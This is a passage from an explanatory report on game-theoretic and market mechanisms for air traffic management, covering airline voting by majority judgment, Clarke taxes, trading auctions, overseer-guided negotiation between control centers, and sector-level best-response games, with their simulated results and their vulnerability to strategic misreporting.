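| 5 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Majority grade | 20 | 40 | 50 |

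Plan 3 wins if everyone is honest. Airline 1 likes plan 3 least and can make plan 2 win instead by grading it 60 rather than 30, which raises plan 2's majority grade to 60. Airline 1 would rather have plan 1, but it cannot help that plan, because the 60 it gives plan 1 is already above the middle grade.

Airline 4 has a much stronger reason to prefer plan 2, but it can't change the outcome by grading differently, because its grade for plan 2 is already above the majority grade and its grade for plan 3 is already below. Airline 5 could give plan 3 a lower grade in the hope of getting plan 1, but plan 2 would win instead, which it likes less than plan 3.

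With equal votes, an airline can therefore gain only if its grades for the winner and for the plan it prefers are both below or both above the two plans' majority grades. If both are below, it may be able to raise the preferred plan's majority grade. If both are above, it may be able to lower the majority grades of the winner and any other plan that would otherwise take its place.

Swaroop simulated how often this happens by letting one airline see all the other grades and then change its own. These are the average shares of airlines that could gain, with equal votes:

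| Number of plans | 5 airlines, random grades | 25 airlines, random grades | 25 airlines, grades from a smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| 15 | 19.4% | 8.1% | 8.4% |

The last column is closest to how airlines would probably grade, since similar plans should get similar grades. Giving airlines unequal voting weights made little difference overall, although an airline with a large weight can move a majority grade further. Ball and colleagues concluded in 2014 that airlines would find it very difficult to gain from false grades. That seems right for 25 airlines and a few plans, particularly because a real airline would not see the other grades first and could hurt itself by guessing wrong. It is less convincing for five airlines and 15 plans.

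The simulations also assume that airlines act alone. Two airlines that coordinate their grades can move a median that neither could move separately. In 2017, Ball and colleagues suggested that the rules prohibit collusion.

### Estimated savings at San Francisco

To estimate what voting might save, Ball and colleagues simulated a summer day in 2007 at San Francisco, with ten airlines and 14 possible programs lasting 3 to 9.5 hours. United had more than half of the flights, so the researchers set its voting weight to 40%. For each program, a model calculated how each airline would cancel, delay and swap flights to limit its losses, and the airlines graded the programs by the resulting costs.

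| | Central planning | Majority judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program chosen | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Total cost to the airlines | $825,808 | $809,297 |

The central planner minimised the cost of ground and air delay, with a minute in the air costing about three times as much as one on the ground, so it chose a cautious program. The airlines accepted slightly more risk of circling because their modelled costs also included missed connections and late aircraft. Their program cost 2% less than the planner's and happened to be the cheapest of the 14. On average, it cost each airline 19% more than the program that airline would have chosen for itself, a smaller gap than under central planning.

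A 2% saving on one simulated day is weak evidence. Taking the median does not inherently favor the cheapest plan, as the example with A, B and C shows, and every simulated airline graded honestly. A central planner that knew the airlines' full costs would also have chosen seven hours. The result mainly suggests that grades can convey information about those costs without requiring airlines to disclose them.

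Staff from American, United, Delta and the cargo carrier UPS tried the system with the FAA in July 2014, on two scenarios at Newark and one at San Francisco. They found it easy to submit grades and liked having predictability as an explicit goal, but they worried about the extra work on days when delays already keep them busy, about near-ties, and about the role of private operators and airports. Ball and colleagues listed several steps still needed before anyone could use the system, including a reliable way to turn the winning goals into an actual program.

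### Votes with a tax and an account

Majority judgment ignores C's large loss because C cannot back its grades with anything of value. Jonker, Meyer and Dignum (2005), in *Towards a Market Mechanism for Airport Traffic Control*, propose a mechanism that accounts for the strength of preferences. It resolves conflicts in an airport's plan for the day, such as when a late aircraft needs its gate but another flight has booked it. Airlines cast weighted votes on possible solutions, and the solution with the greatest total benefit wins. To discourage exaggeration, an airline whose vote changes the result pays for the others' loss through a Clarke tax, which works like the Clarke payments for slots.

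Suppose A, B and C voted on the two programs this way, with weights in euros. C would put €24,000 on the short program, and A and B would put €8,000 each on the long one, so the short program would win. Without C's vote the long one would have won, so C would pay the €16,000 that A and B together lose and still be €8,000 better off.

If A claimed that the long program was worth €17,000 to it, that program would win by €25,000 to €24,000. But A would then owe a tax of €16,000, C's loss minus B's gain, for a program actually worth €8,000 to it.

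The tax would exactly cover A's and B's losses, but paying it to them would bring back the incentive to misreport, as can happen with revenue from selling slots. A could claim a loss of €10,000 to receive more. If the tax is not paid to the losers, however, an airline could lose one vote after another without compensation. Jonker and colleagues add accounts so that the mechanism treats all airlines fairly "to some extent". The airport can choose how much total benefit to give up for fairness, and the mechanism compensates airlines disadvantaged by their position.

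Jonker, Dignum and Meyer (2008), in *Currency Systems for Efficient and Equitable Exchange Among Selfish Agents*, show how balances can limit unfairness in a related system that uses an auction instead of votes. When an airline causes a conflict, the others name a price for helping, and the airline pays for the cheapest solution unless it solves the problem itself. The exchange is fair if, over many conflicts, each airline has given as much help as it has received.

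In one approach, an airline that receives help owes a favour that takes similar effort. For example, if one aircraft leaves the landing queue so that another, short of fuel, can land at once, the second aircraft's airline owes only the effort of giving up a place in the queue. If repayment were based on benefit, it would owe the value of avoiding a crash.

If no balance may fall below a floor of −*F* and all airlines charge exactly what their help costs them, then with *k* airlines

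net help that any airline has given ≤ (*k* − 1) × *F*

The balances always add up to zero, so one airline can be owed only as much as the others owe, and the floor limits their debts. With five airlines and a floor of −€10,000, no airline can have given more than €40,000 of help beyond what it received. A stricter floor makes the exchange fairer, but an airline that has reached it can no longer pay for help and must solve its own problems, even when others could do so more cheaply.

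The guarantee fails if airlines charge more than their costs, because an airline can then build up a large balance by doing little. Jonker and colleagues propose that each airline issue its own currency. The other airlines would value that currency by the reputation of the airline that issued it and of those that have used it.

### Paying others to agree

The trading auction for consensus lets airlines settle on a common plan without a vote or an auctioneer. In the version that Im, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction*, propose, they trade something other than the plan itself, such as carbon credits. It works as follows:

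1. The airlines take turns in a fixed order. Each names the plan it likes best, taking into account the credits it would pay or receive if that plan won.
2. Naming a plan raises what the airline will pay if that plan wins by *n* × *d* credits, where *n* is the number of airlines and *d* is the current trading unit. Every airline, including the one that named the plan, is promised *d* credits.
3. If an earlier situation comes up again and the airlines still disagree, they reduce the trading unit by a fixed proportion, for example to 90% of its size, and continue.
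4. The auction stops when they all name the same plan, or when each is almost indifferent between the plans that they keep naming. They then make only the payments attached to the winning plan.

At each turn, an airline compares the plans by

profit = value of a credit × (credits received − credits paid) − cost of the plan

Suppose that the trading unit is one credit and that a credit is worth €1,000 to each of A, B and C. When an airline names a plan, it promises one credit to each of the other two. The table shows how much each airline prefers the long program to the short one, in thousands of euros and including the promised credits:

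| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | −24 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | −20 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | −16 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

In each of these rounds, A and B name the long program and C names the short one. After four rounds, A and B no longer prefer either program. If they break ties in favour of the short one, all three name it in the fifth round. C pays eight credits, and A and B get four each. After these payments, the delay costs A and B €12,000 each and C €20,000.

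The auction finds the cheaper program here because the payments for each plan add up to zero. Each row of the table therefore adds up to −8, the difference in total cost, so the airlines cannot all prefer the long program. This result depends on a credit being worth the same to every airline. If C had few credits and valued each at €4,000, its loss of €24,000 would count as only six credits against a combined gain of sixteen for A and B, and the long program would win. Apart from rounding by the trading unit, the auction minimises cost in credits, so it favours airlines that have plenty of them.

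### Reaching agreement in time

The auction always ends. Credits move in fixed steps and the profits stay within limits, so there are finitely many possible situations and one must eventually recur. Im and colleagues show that when this happens, the profits of any airline from the plans still in play differ by no more than

(number of plans + 1) × *d* × (*n* − 1) × highest value of a credit to any airline

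Each repetition without agreement makes *d* smaller, so the airlines eventually become almost indifferent. The proof does not guarantee a quick result, because its limit on the number of turns has more than 180 digits for four aircraft and 24 plans.

Simulated runs were much shorter. In 1,000 simulations, four aircraft used the auction to choose among the 24 possible orders in which they could pass a point in the sky. They needed a median of 53 turns and at most 380. At one message a second, the median run would take about a minute and the longest about six and a half minutes. The aircraft chose the lowest-cost order in at least three-quarters of the runs, and the worst result cost 20.3% more. Costs were spread more evenly among the aircraft (a median Gini coefficient of 0.181) than under a majority vote or when a randomly chosen aircraft decided.

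Stopping the auction early makes these results much worse. When Im and colleagues stopped it after five turns and took the most popular order, the median cost was 182.7% above the minimum and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.449. An authority that needs a quick decision would therefore have to start the auction well before the deadline.

Airlines broadcast only their choices, so they do not have to disclose their costs, but they can still choose dishonestly. *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (Im, 2026) lists incentive compatibility among the auction's properties, whereas the 2025 paper assumes that an airline picks its best option at each turn without planning ahead. An airline that does plan ahead can gain. In the example, if A names the long program in rounds five and six, when it no longer prefers that program, the others still settle on the short program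 in round seven. A then receives seven credits instead of four, B still gets four, and C pays 11 instead of eight.

The order of play can also affect which plan wins and who pays, so Im and colleagues suggest rotating who goes first or choosing the first player at random.

### Adding an overseer

The auction can choose only among the plans on offer, and all of them may be poor. Im, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight*, therefore add an overseer that influences which plans the parties propose. Their parties are the managers of neighbouring airspace, each of whom wants to reduce congestion in their own area. Each round has four steps:

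1. The overseer announces a weight for each manager, starting at zero. Every manager proposes the plan that minimises its own congestion cost plus the weighted costs of all the managers.
2. The managers choose one of these plans through the trading auction.
3. The overseer compares what each manager has agreed to pay with its reserve of credits. If everyone can pay, the process ends.
4. If not, the overseer raises the weights of the managers that cannot pay, in proportion to how far they fall short relative to their reserves, and starts another round.

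A manager runs short when the plan it wants is expensive for the others to accept. In the next round, all the managers give more weight to that manager's costs when they design their proposals, so the proposals become more alike and agreement requires smaller payments.

The overseer controls how long this goes on through a "tax" parameter κ, although nobody pays an actual tax:

value of a credit to a manager = 1 / (κ × the manager's reserve)

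With a high κ, credits are worth little, so managers have to promise more of them to persuade the others. Reserves run out more often, which leads to more rounds and more cooperative proposals. Let *B* be the largest difference that the choice of plan could make to any manager's cost. Im and colleagues give a limit on the number of rounds:

number of rounds ≤ κ × *B*, rounded up

The printed proof leaves out the costs that managers share. The argument still works if every manager proposes its true best plan, but the limit then doubles from κ*B* to 2κ*B*. All the simulated runs stayed below κ*B*.

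A second limit concerns how far the chosen plan in round *r* can be from the best one for the system as a whole:

excess total cost ≤ *n* × *B* × (δ + 1/*r*)

Here δ measures how unevenly the managers' costs count, and is zero if they all count equally and the managers' own interests no longer matter. No plan can cost any manager more than *B* above another plan, so the excess can never be greater than *n* × *B*. The limit is therefore useful only if δ + 1/*r* is below 1, which cannot happen before the third round. If all managers run short equally often, the limit falls to 2*nB*/*r* and is useful from the third round on. If only one of three managers ever runs short, the limit stays at 4/3 of *nB* after the first round and is never useful. Im and colleagues note that uneven reserves tend to cause this imbalance.

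### Rerouting flights over three control centers

Im and colleagues tested the process on the FAA's Collaborative Trajectory Options Program. In their version, the Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta control centers negotiate over which of the airlines' listed routes to use for 30 flights that cross all three areas. Each flight has five options. A center's cost measures how complex its traffic is, and Im and colleagues measured fairness by the Gini coefficient of the three costs.

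The 10,000 trials used different values of κ and different reserves. In the group where credits were worth most, 98.4% of trials ended after one round, so the overseer hardly ever intervened. In the group where credits were worth least, the final plan had a lower total cost than the first-round plan in 90.3% of trials and a lower Gini coefficient in 79.1%.

With a high κ, the results came close to those of a central planner minimising total complexity. Picking the best-scoring of the managers' original proposals did about as well as the auction with a low κ, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better proposals in later rounds. Assigning routes in order of departure did worse, and a majority vote did worse still. The vote was a weak competitor, though, because three centers that each propose a plan will usually vote for their own, and the simulation broke ties at random.

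A typical trial took four seconds of computing time, nearly all of it to generate proposals. The process relies less on trust than a sale of slots does, because the overseer can calculate traffic complexity from shared data instead of asking the centers for it. For the same reason, it is a weaker test of self-interested behaviour. Even the value of a credit, which the centers keep private from one another, follows from κ and a reserve that the overseer knows.

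The three centers also all belong to the FAA, which could tell them to cooperate. Negotiation might make more sense in Europe, where neighboring centers often belong to different national organizations. In either case, airlines submit the routes but take no part in the bargaining, and the Gini coefficient does not measure how the detours are distributed among them. A plan that spreads the workload evenly over Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta could still send the same airline's flights on detours every day.

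## Letting each sector adjust its own flights

The Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta control centers negotiated, with an overseer nudging each manager towards plans that the others could accept. In a simpler arrangement without negotiation, the manager of each sector controls the departure times of some flights and keeps changing them as long as this helps. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (Im, Delahaye and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement for regions where no central body has authority over all the traffic, such as parts of Asia. The players are the sectors, and airlines make no decisions even though their flights are delayed.

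### Best responses and where they end

In the earlier example, the through-flight T competes with local flight L1 for sector 1 in period 1 and with local flight L2 for sector 2 in period 2. Manager 1 controls T and L1, manager 2 controls L2, and either can hold a flight for one period. Each manager cares only about overload in their own sector.

A manager's best response is the choice that suits that manager best, given what the others have currently chosen. Suppose the managers take turns and manager 2 goes first:

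| Step | Overload in sector 1 | Overload in sector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All flights on time | period 1 | period 2 |
| Manager 2 holds L2 | period 1 | none |
| Manager 1 holds T | none | period 3 |
| Manager 2 lets L2 go on time | none | none |

In the third step, manager 1 clears sector 1 by pushing T into sector 2 at the same time as L2. This overloads sector 2, and manager 2 has to deal with it.

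The turns end at a Nash equilibrium, where no manager can do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria. In the first, shown in the table, T waits and both local flights leave on time. In the second, T leaves on time and both local flights wait. The second has twice as much delay, but neither sector is overloaded, so neither manager has a reason to change anything.

In some games the turns never end, because each improvement for one player gives another a reason to move. This cannot happen in a potential game with finitely many choices. In a potential game, a single quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever only that player changes their choice. Every improvement therefore lowers the potential, which can fall only finitely many times. The best-known examples are congestion games, in which a player's cost depends on how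 many others use the same road or service. *Dynamic network congestion games* (2020) credits Rosenthal with proving that these are potential games.

The sector game is not generally a potential game if managers count only their own overload. When manager 1 pushed T into sector 2, manager 1's overload fell and manager 2's rose by the same amount.

### A cooperation factor and a rule

Im and colleagues measure a sector's overload *L* by adding up the excess aircraft over time. A sector with room for ten aircraft that contains 12 for five minutes has an overload of ten aircraft-minutes. Each manager minimises

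cost to manager *i* = *L_i* + κ × (sum of *L_j* over all other sectors)

where κ, the cooperation factor, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the manager ignores the other sectors, and at 1 every manager minimises the total.

With κ = 1 the total overload is itself the potential, so the turns must end. For lower values, Im and colleagues add a rule that no manager may create an overload in any sector at a time when it had none. The list of overloaded sectors and times can then only get shorter. As long as the list stays the same, the game has the potential

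Φ = κ × total overload + (1 − κ) × time that flights spend in their own manager's sector while it is overloaded

This works because, with a fixed list, each minute that a flight spends in an overloaded sector adds exactly one minute of overload. A manager's move therefore changes Φ and the manager's own cost by the same amount. The turns can't go on forever with the same list, and the list can shrink only finitely many times, so the process stops.

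The rule also affects which flights wait. In the example, once manager 2 has held L2, manager 1 may no longer hold T, because that would create a new overload in sector 2. Manager 1 has to hold L1 instead, and T leaves on time. If manager 1 goes first and κ is above zero, T waits, because holding it clears both sectors. Whoever sets the order of turns can therefore decide which flights wait.

### Why some overload can remain

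The process can stop before it has cleared every sector, partly because managers with κ = 0 have no motive to help other sectors. Suppose L2 is already in the air, so manager 2 can't hold it. Manager 1 can clear sector 1 by holding either T or L1. Holding T would also clear sector 2, but a manager who ignores sector 2 may hold L1 instead. Sector 2 then stays overloaded, and manager 2 can't fix this.

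Any κ above zero breaks this tie in favour of holding T, but the process can still stop with a sector overloaded. Suppose instead that L1 is in the air and L2 is due in sector 2 one period later, in period 3. Manager 1 can only hold T, but T would then meet L2 in sector 2 in period 3, so the rule forbids the hold. Manager 2 could make room by holding L2, but that alone would not reduce any overload. The process therefore stops with sector 1 overloaded, although holding both T and L2 would remove every overload.

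The final schedule is thus an equilibrium only among the moves that the rule permits. In this last case, if κ is below 1 and the rule is removed, manager 1 would hold T, and manager 2 would respond by holding L2.

### A month of traffic near Brest

Im and colleagues tested the process on a month of flights through the 28 sectors of the Brest region in France. The manager of the first Brest sector a flight crossed could delay its departure by up to 30 minutes, in steps of five. The researchers set their own limit of ten aircraft at a time for every sector, or seven in a harder test, so the results do not measure Brest's actual overload.

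They compared the process with two central methods. First-come-first-served took the flights in order of scheduled departure and held each one until it caused no overload, or until it reached the 30-minute limit. The central optimiser minimised the total overload. These are average results:

| | Managers, κ = 0 | Managers, κ above 0 | First-come-first-served | Central optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
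| Overload removed, room for ten | 71% | 99.0–99.3% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Overload removed, room for seven | 51.2% | 80.2–80.6% | 77.6% | 88.2% |
| Delay per flight, room for seven, minutes | 8.3 | 14.2–14.3 | 3.7 | 17.9 |
| The same after a further step, minutes | 1.5 | 2.5 | – | 2.6 |

Nearly all of κ's effect came from raising it from 0 to a tiny positive value. Values of 0.000001, 0.5 and 1 gave almost the same results. At 0.000001, a manager would accept one more second of overload in their own sector only if it saved the other sectors more than a million seconds. No manager's flights spent even half that long in other sectors in a day, so no manager ever had to make that trade. The small κ acts as a tie-breaker, much like the €1 penalty on overtaking in the artificial networks. Managers who have several ways to clear their own sector pick the one that helps the other sectors most.

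The advantage over first-come-first-served was only one to three percentage points. First-come-first-served was also much faster, averaging 0.04 seconds with room for ten aircraft, compared with just over a second for the managers and eight seconds for the central optimiser. The main argument for the sector game is therefore that it lets managers decide for their own sectors. The managers still need shared flight plans, a common order of turns and a check of every move against the whole network. An organisation has to provide these, but it would not need the power to delay flights.

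Managers could also game this system by understating their sector's capacity, which Im and colleagues take as given. A manager with room for ten aircraft might declare room for only eight. The rule would then keep other managers from pushing flights into the sector sooner, and cooperative neighbours would move more of their traffic out of its way. But airlines cannot gain by exaggerating their costs, because nobody asks them to report costs.

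### Delay that serves no purpose

Flights were delayed by an average of 14.2 minutes when the sectors made the decisions and 17.9 minutes under the central optimiser, compared with 3.7 minutes under first-come-first-served. Neither of the first two methods counts delay, so holding a flight for 30 minutes is as good as holding it for five if both remove the same overload. With κ above zero, about a third of all flights waited the full 30 minutes. First-come-first-served avoids these needlessly long holds because it stops at the first delay that works.

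Im and colleagues therefore added a step that minimises delay without raising the overload of any sector. This step cut the average delay to 2.5 minutes and the share of flights with any delay from about 62% to 16%, so most of the original delay was unnecessary. The new average is below that of first-come-first-served, but the researchers did not apply the same step to that method. The central optimiser's average of 2.6 minutes is arguably better, because the optimiser also removed more overload.

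The managers do not reach this improved schedule by taking turns, and the schedule may not be an equilibrium. Im and colleagues leave it to later work to find a decentralised process that reaches it. In the three-flight example, the extra step would make T wait, just as minimising average delay does.

The extra step also raised the Gini index of delay from about 0.58 to 0.74. Here the index compares sectors by the average delay of the flights assigned to them, so it rises when a few sectors account for most of the delay. The average gap between two sectors in minutes is twice the index times the mean delay, so it can shrink while the index rises if the mean falls enough. If the mean over sectors is close to the mean over flights, the gap fell from about 16 minutes to about four.

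As in the negotiation between control centers, the index does not show how delay is distributed among airlines, or even among flights. If a manager's 20 flights wait three minutes on average, the index is the same whether twelve of them waited five minutes each or two waited 30 minutes each.

### When aircraft or airlines are the players

Other models let flights or their operators choose. In *XDQN* (2023), each flight is a software agent that learns how much ground delay to take. Every ten minutes of simulated time, it decides whether to add more delay, based on its current delay and the overloaded sectors on its route. Its designers reward it for avoiding both overload and delay, so it doesn't necessarily act as its airline would.

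*Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two aircraft want the same runway and each can land or yield. Suppose yielding means a five-minute delay, and landing at the same time counts as a 500-minute delay for each aircraft. One equilibrium is for each to land with a probability of 1%. Yielding and landing then both average five minutes of delay, so neither aircraft can do better by changing its own strategy, yet the runway stays empty 98% of the time.

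A coordinator can improve on this by tossing a coin and telling one aircraft to land and the other to yield, which lowers the average delay cost to 2.5 minutes. Each aircraft does best to follow the advice if it expects the other to, so this is a correlated equilibrium. In simulations with queues of aircraft as the players, such recommendations cut the average delay cost by 1.8% to 50.4% compared with equilibria reached without coordination.

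*Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) applies the idea to airlines that choose which aircraft leave their gates. The coordinator can only estimate the airlines' costs, so it looks for recommendations that the airlines would probably still follow if the estimates were somewhat wrong. In a simulated hour with five airlines, these recommendations lowered accumulated delay costs by about 6% to 9% compared with releasing aircraft in schedule order. The simulated airlines looked only four minutes ahead, but a real airline might ignore a recommendation now to gain later.

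Airlines can also compete through what they report. Kim and Hansen, in *The Effects of User Competition in Air Traffic Management Initiatives*, analyse identical flights that choose between a direct route and a detour. Suppose there are 30 flights, each route has a slot every two minutes, and the detour takes ten minutes longer. A minute in the air costs as much as two on the ground. The figures are average costs in minutes of ground delay:

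| | Lowest total cost | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on the direct route | 20 | 25 |
| Average cost on the direct route | 20 | 25 |
| Flights on the detour | 10 | 5 |
| Average cost on the detour | 30 | 25 |
| Total cost | 700 | 750 |

The allocation with the lowest total cost leaves flights on the detour worse off, so each airline has a reason to overstate the cost of flying time. Kim and Hansen show that airlines gain nothing by exaggerating further once all of them report twice the true ratio, here four instead of two. The authority then produces the equilibrium while believing it has minimised the total, which is in fact 7% higher than the minimum. If the flights instead took turns to pick the best remaining slot, the total would be 700. In a larger example with 50 flights and four routes, letting flights choose in order of submission also cost less than the equilibrium reached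 through exaggeration.

Competition can also affect which kinds of airline prosper. *Strategic Allocation of Flight Plans in Air Traffic Management* (Gurtner and Lillo, 2017) simulates airlines with one flight each. When a sector is full, low-cost airlines delay their flights and traditional airlines fly around it. Each type does better when it is rarer, because it competes less with its own kind, so the mix settles where both do equally well. When departures come in well-separated waves, this mix contains more low-cost airlines than the mix that maximizes total satisfaction. The loss may be small, since total satisfaction hardly changes near its peak in some of the simulations.

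### How far an equilibrium can be from the optimum

The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the three-flight sector game, the best equilibrium has one period of delay, which is also the minimum, and the worst has two, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2.

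If T crosses *k* full sectors, each with one local flight, T going on time while all *k* local flights wait is still an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is then *k*, which has no upper limit. *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems* (2014) cites a similar theorem for congestion games with very many small players. In those games, capacity limits on resources can make the worst equilibrium arbitrarily bad, although the best can be as efficient as it would be without them.

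Much therefore depends on which equilibrium the players reach. Im gives a small example in which temporary incentives steer the players' best responses towards a chosen equilibrium. But someone has to choose that equilibrium, which in the three-flight game means deciding whether T or the local flights should wait.
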